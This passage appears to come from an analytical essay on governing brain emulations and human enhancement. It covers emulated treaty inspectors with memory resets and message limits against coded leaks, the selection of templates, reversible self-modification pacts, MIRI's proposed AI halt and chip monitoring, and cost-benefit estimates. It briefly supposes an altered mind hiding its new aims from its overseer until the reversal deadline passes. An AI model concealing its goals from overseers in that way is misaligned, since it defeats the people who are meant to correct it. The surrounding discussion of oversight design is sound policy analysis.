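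Hanson worries most about slow decay. In large software systems, for example, programmers hastily add features until every part depends on many others and each further change is harder than the last. Eventually someone discards the system and writes a new one. Hanson sees similar rigidity in legal codes, old firms and empires. Such failures matter less when a competitor can take over, but a world government would have no competitors. He leaves open whether global governance resembles an ageing organism or a biosphere that keeps innovating, and whether a simple system with few dependencies would avoid the problem.

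Bostrom's minimal singleton would be simple in that sense, apart from the inspections. Decay would also make permanent oppression less likely, since a decaying tyranny may fall. But that helps little if it takes centuries, and a good singleton would decay too. Staffing it with exact copies of its founders would keep its aims fixed, but the copies might be unable to adapt to problems the founders had never imagined.

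### Inspectors from rival states

Shulman suggested how states that distrust each other might enforce a treaty without first submitting to a common government. He imagined two powers, each governed by copies of its own tested template. A treaty to restrict dangerous technology would normally fail because neither side would let the other's inspectors see its secrets. Emulated inspectors could solve this problem by examining the secrets and then forgetting them.

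Each inspection team would include copies from every member state. The team would run inside a program designed to protect the inspectors from tampering, and anyone could read the program's code. The inspectors would all watch the same camera and sensor feeds, and each would have a separate way to raise the alarm. Messages to the outside would be short and public, so that nobody could hide a coded message in them. At regular intervals, the team would return to its saved state and lose whatever it had learned about the host's defences.

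The limit on messages could be very strict. If an inspector may send one of four agreed messages a day at a fixed time, she can transmit at most 2 bits a day, or 730 bits a year, enough for about 90 letters of text. If she could choose the second at which to send it, the timing could carry another 16 bits a day, so the rules would have to fix the time as well as the wording.

Forgetting also makes gradual violations harder to detect, because a state might build a forbidden laboratory so slowly that no single day's inspection looked suspicious. The team could leave notes for its next version, but the host would worry about someone stealing detailed notes.

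The design also assumes that everyone trusts the hardware. A host that controlled the inspectors' computer could show them false pictures, alter their minds or secretly copy them to practise deceiving them. Publishing the program's code does not prove that the machine is running that program. Rival states would need chips that all of them had examined and a building that none of them could enter alone. Shulman only briefly sketched the design and did not explain how to achieve this. Securing the hardware may still be easier than trusting a rival's promises, because a few machines can be inspected more thoroughly than a government.

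Emulated inspectors would also be scarce at first, yet Shulman wanted them to observe and test every citizen of the member states. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that stock could run 2,000 inspectors. djbinder also doubts that emulations would add much legitimacy to oversight when human inspectors could use AI tools. An AI inspector's memory of its findings could be erased just as completely, though states might find its loyalties harder to judge than those of a person they had chosen.

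Joint teams could form only once governments already ran on large numbers of loyal copies, and by then the race to create those copies would be over. Shulman saw this difficulty and warned that competition might make emulations quite inhuman before they managed to coordinate. He suggested that people might do best to shape the character of the earliest ones.

### Choosing the first people to copy

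If a few early emulations become templates for millions, their characters will matter more than those of any later generation. Shulman proposed selecting, testing and cultivating them carefully. The developer or a licensing body would choose the volunteers and study the first copies in staged situations before allowing more. A firm that copied someone without approval would be hard to detect unless it sold the copy's work openly or inspectors were watching its computers.

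In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson took Shulman to assume that a mind's values are a small part of it that engineers can store and copy separately, and he doubted that values separate so neatly. If they do not, testing may be unreliable, because a copy who passes every laboratory test of kindness may act differently once she has new skills, more power or a thousand subordinates.

Suppose that 1 in 100 candidates would abuse great power, and that tests reject 90 percent of these while passing everyone else. About 1 in 1,000 of those who pass is then dangerous. If one person is the template for all the copies, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all of them are dangerous. With ten templates, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to about 1 percent, but the copies of the other nine can probably stop that person's copies. Using several templates is therefore safer, unless the tests all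 miss the same flaw in all ten people.

Someone still has to decide who selects the people to be emulated. A military might value obedience, and an employer would prefer people who do not mind being deleted. An international panel could at least publish its criteria and give several countries a veto, though a firm racing its competitors would resent the delay. Selection also does not prevent later competition. If the market rewards a different character, the descendants of less scrupulous developers' emulations may soon outnumber those of the carefully chosen ones.

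### Pacts to reverse self-modification

Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" for minds that want to improve themselves without losing their values. Before making a change, a person gives agents she trusts the power to undo it if they believe it has altered her in a way she would not have approved beforehand. An emulation could give an unaltered copy of herself the authority to reverse the change within a set time.

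This is the least coercive of the proposals, since it binds only those who join. But its usefulness is limited because the people most eager to change would have the least reason to join. An altered emulation might also hide her new aims until the time for reversal had passed. The overseer could reduce that risk by inspecting the software directly and by extending the trial when the results were unclear.

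Many small changes could still add up to a large one. Suppose each round preserves 98 percent of the original person's remaining values, and the overseer considers a 2 percent loss acceptable. After 50 rounds, only about 36 percent of those values would remain. If each improved version oversees the next, nobody compares the result with the original. Keeping the original person on the panel would allow that comparison, but she might no longer understand the mind she was judging.

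If an altered emulation has lived for a year and wants to continue, restoring the earlier version may amount to killing her. The pact could instead require the overseer to pause her and store her state, and a court might then decide whether she could ever run again.

### Halting AI and enhancing people first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that works to prevent human extinction from AI, wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research describes how governments would first build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere. They could then use it for a short pause, perhaps after an AI disaster alarmed them, and later for a long moratorium. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue.

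Inspectors would monitor the advanced chips that AI developers need. MIRI considers this promising because few firms make the chips, but warns that it will become less promising if the supply chain expands before monitoring begins. Governments would also restrict publication of algorithms that let developers build superintelligence with much less computing power, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. A country that doesn't favour a halt might still support the off switch for use in emergencies.

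The usual objection is that a body with such powers could become tyrannical. MIRI replies that every safe path requires some coordination, and that oppression is more likely if one country races to superintelligence and then controls everyone else. It considers the danger relatively low if many countries build the off switch together. This is a good argument against a national race, but it compares two ways of concentrating power, so it will not reassure someone who opposes both.

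People associated with MIRI have long wanted to use the time gained from a halt to make humans more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in a discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, no longer believed that the present civilization could solve alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought academic institutions could not tell real progress from bogus work, so people would have to become more intelligent first.

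The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, argues that AI should not do this work instead. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an AI that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could reliably check its proposals. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* calls human enhancement "one of the most hopeful strategies available", though not an easy or guaranteed one, and adds that smarter people might also write better treaties and laws.

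Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, argued that if institutions cannot tell whether alignment work is sound, policymakers cannot tell whether Yudkowsky is right that alignment is hard. Dai concluded that Yudkowsky should also emphasize other reasons for a pause. The same problem would return at the end of the pause, when enhanced researchers who believed they had solved alignment would still have to convince governments run mostly by people who could not follow the proof.

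Enhancement might also produce more people who can build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen, who supports enhancement but opposes most emulation research, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that more intelligence would lower the risk overall. He lists the arguments against this view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The danger seems greatest during a halt to AI development that relies on controlling chips, because one brilliant researcher could find an algorithm that needs far fewer of them.

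Time is the more immediate problem. A reader of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal for funding, objected that a child enhanced today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replied elsewhere that implants or signalling molecules might in theory work much faster than genetic methods, and that there was a substantial chance of having enough time even for genetics. The claim about genetics was more plausible before forecasters began to expect that AI could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Enhanced children can now help only if a halt to AI development begins soon and lasts for decades.

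The proposal coordinates AI development but lets anyone pursue enhancement. If a halt stopped countries from using AI to get ahead, they might try harder to do so by enhancing their people. In the earlier model of two rivals, *r*, the advantage of being ahead, would rise, and enhancements that countries had avoided as too harmful might become worth adopting. A treaty that halted AI in order to enhance people would therefore need rules on enhancement too.

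### What speed is worth when a halt may collapse

If a halt might not last, arriving sooner with enhanced people or emulations is valuable. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder estimates how valuable for emulations. Suppose the halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing in each short period, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it survives until time *t* is then e^(−*ht*). Suppose also that emulations take time *T* to build with extra funding, and *T* + Δ without it. The funding makes a difference only if the halt survives to *T* and then collapses within the next Δ. The probability of that is

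e^(−*hT*) − e^(−*h*(*T*+Δ)) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The approximation holds when *h*Δ is small. A higher *h* makes a collapse within the period Δ more likely, but also makes the halt less likely to last until *T*. The gain is largest, at Δ/(e*T*), when *h* = 1/*T*, which means the expected length of the halt equals the time needed to build emulations.

The memo sets *T* at 12 months and Δ, the time saved by spending $100 million before AGI, at 0.3 months. According to the memo, the saving would be this small because AI would soon surpass most of the earlier work.

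| Expected length of halt | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

djbinder uses 0.3 percent, since the collapse rate is unlikely to be the one that makes speed most valuable. The memo also gives a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful and governments would manage a halt, and assumes that having emulations in time would then lower existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives its estimate that $100 million lowers existential risk by about three in a million.

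A constant collapse rate is unrealistic because treaties come up for renewal and governments change at elections, so the danger may be concentrated on a few dates. If a halt has a 20 percent chance of ending at a renewal in month 12, finishing just before that date instead of just after raises the chance of finishing while the halt still holds by 20 percentage points. But developers rarely know their finishing date that precisely. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 12-month period around the renewal, finishing 0.3 months sooner has only a 2.5 percent chance of moving it across the deadline, and the expected gain falls to 0.5 percentage points. Concentrated risk therefore matters mainly to a project that is nearly finished.

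The rate of collapse could also rise as chips became cheaper and harder to monitor, or fall as inspectors gained experience. More importantly, the research itself could affect the rate. With an expected halt of 12 months, the chance of collapse is about 8.3 percent a month. If funding emulation raised that to about 8.5 percent, for instance by giving AI developers new ideas, the increase would cancel the whole benefit of finishing 0.3 months sooner. Funding could also help the halt last by giving impatient governments something to wait for.

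The 12-month figure assumes that AI already does most of the scientific work. The kind of halt MIRI wants might begin before such AI existed, or forbid its use. The wait could then last decades, and funding might shorten it by years instead of days. *New cause area* similarly estimates that having human enhancement ready in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by perhaps a percentage point, though Benson-Tilsen calls some of the underlying assumptions questionable.

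The same formula shows what that claim requires, though ten years is a large enough saving to need the exact version. Saving ten years raises the chance that enhanced people are ready before the halt ends by at most about 8 percentage points, and it does so when the halt has a 2.2 percent chance of collapsing each year. Lowering the overall risk by one percentage point would then require, for example, a 30 percent chance that a halt happens and a 40-point reduction in risk if enhanced people are ready before it ends. Those numbers are optimistic, but a halt that lasts for decades leaves far more time for useful work than one that lasts for months.

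### Narrower controls on research

Some controls do not require a world authority or a halt to AI. The table shows how four of them might work.

| Step | Who acts | What they control | How cheating might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Charities and research agencies | Which projects receive money | Audits of the work |
| Staged animal tests | Regulators or ethics boards | Permission to scan a human brain | Large orders of equipment |
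| Limits on release | Laboratories, funders and journals | Publication of data and models | Leaked files, often too late |
| Licences for scans | A national or international body | Who may store or run a person's scan | Inspections of data centres |

Funders have unusual influence because the field is so small. According to djbinder, fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, with total funding of probably only tens of millions of dollars a year. In a reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes wrote that he would want to know the details of an emulation project before firmly judging it harmful. A funder could ask for those details before paying. It might support work that maps the brain's wiring, but require any team studying how connections change to explain who would see its results.

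The obvious weakness is that a company with as much private money as Flourish can ignore a charity's conditions. Funders can still avoid adding to the danger, and can attach conditions to data that companies want to use. Broader restrictions would do more harm. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* sees a case for holding off on the sciences that lead to uploading until people understand its risks better. But it concludes that the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks, since better imaging also helps with medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection.

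Staged testing is the step developers have most reason to accept. A team that found that its scan had missed an important molecule could not rescan the same brain. djbinder therefore expects a careful project to emulate at least one mouse, and perhaps monkeys, before any person. The Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop gave a $2,000 grant to a group with a more gradual plan. The group wanted to emulate the simplest set of neurons it could find, check that the emulation had kept a memory, and then move on to more complex systems. A regulator could require an emulated animal to pass agreed tests of learning and long-term memory before anyone scanned a human brain.

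A secret human scan would be difficult at first. The memo estimates that finishing one in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and, at the peak, 1,500 to 4,000 workers, so a hidden laboratory with 500 microscopes would need 32 years. The rule would become harder to enforce as microscopes improved. Animal tests would also produce the partial emulations that Benson-Tilsen fears. A rule that protects the first human emulation could therefore make AI more dangerous unless the regulator also limited what the teams released.

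At the workshop, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart stressed the need to keep technical insights about emulation confidential, according to the Foresight Institute. Laboratories could publish maps of animal brains but withhold the rules by which connections change. Withholding them would slow some medical research, because the same rules may help explain memory loss. A secure facility could let approved scientists analyse the data without taking it away. This would prevent the easy copying that followed the release of the fly connectome, though someone could still remember an idea and use it elsewhere.

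Human scans need the strictest limits. A licence could specify what the person had consented to, how many copies could run and for what purpose. As long as an emulation needs thousands of chips, inspectors can look for unlicensed emulations in large data centres. If engineers found a way to run them on far fewer chips, inspectors would miss most of them, and protection would depend on securing the scan file itself. The licensing body could encrypt each scan and divide the key among custodians in several countries, so that no single government could start a copy. Dividing the key would also make it harder for the licensing body to misuse its own collection, but none of these measures would help once a thief had a decrypted scan.

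### The case for leaving development free

Every one of these controls has a downside, often for patients. An implant that restores speech helps someone now, while most of the catastrophes are theoretical. Suppose a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, and a rule delays it by one year. In a world of eight billion people, the rule saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. So medical benefits do not automatically outweigh a precaution, even if we count only people now alive. But nobody has shown that any particular limit on neuroscience would lower the risk by that much, and a badly chosen one might not lower it at all.

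Supporters of freedom also argue that each person has a right to decide what happens to her own brain. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Anita Fowler of the emulation group Carboncopies emphasized agency and self-determination, and argued that emulation could help with illness, hunger and existential risks. An adult who may refuse brain surgery arguably has an equal right to choose an implant that makes her more attentive. Competition can weaken that freedom by putting people who refuse at a disadvantage, but a ban removes the choice. It would be fairer to forbid employers to demand implants, as UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology suggests, and let people choose for themselves.

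The right to change oneself does not extend so easily to creating other people. A parent who selects an embryo chooses for a child, and someone who sells a scan of her brain may commit thousands of copies to work she will never have to do. If those copies are conscious, they have interests of their own. Her consent before the scan carries some weight, but an unlimited right to copy would let one person bind many others for life.

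The fear of central power is the hardest objection to answer. An office that licensed minds, held their scans and searched computers for unlicensed copies would have the powers a tyrant would want, even if its founders cared only about safety. Dividing those powers among countries would help, but would make the office slower and easier for one member to block. Leaving development free avoids creating such an office and lets societies try different rules, so a mistake in one country need not spread to the others.

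Even Hanson's alternative of property, contract and trade needs governments to enforce it. National law can deal with most of the harms of an implant or a drug, which stays in one person's body. But a thief could run a stolen copy of an emulation in any country with enough computers, so protecting emulations would require courts and police to cooperate across borders. Freedom to develop emulations would be safe for the emulations only if most countries agreed to treat stealing one as a crime.
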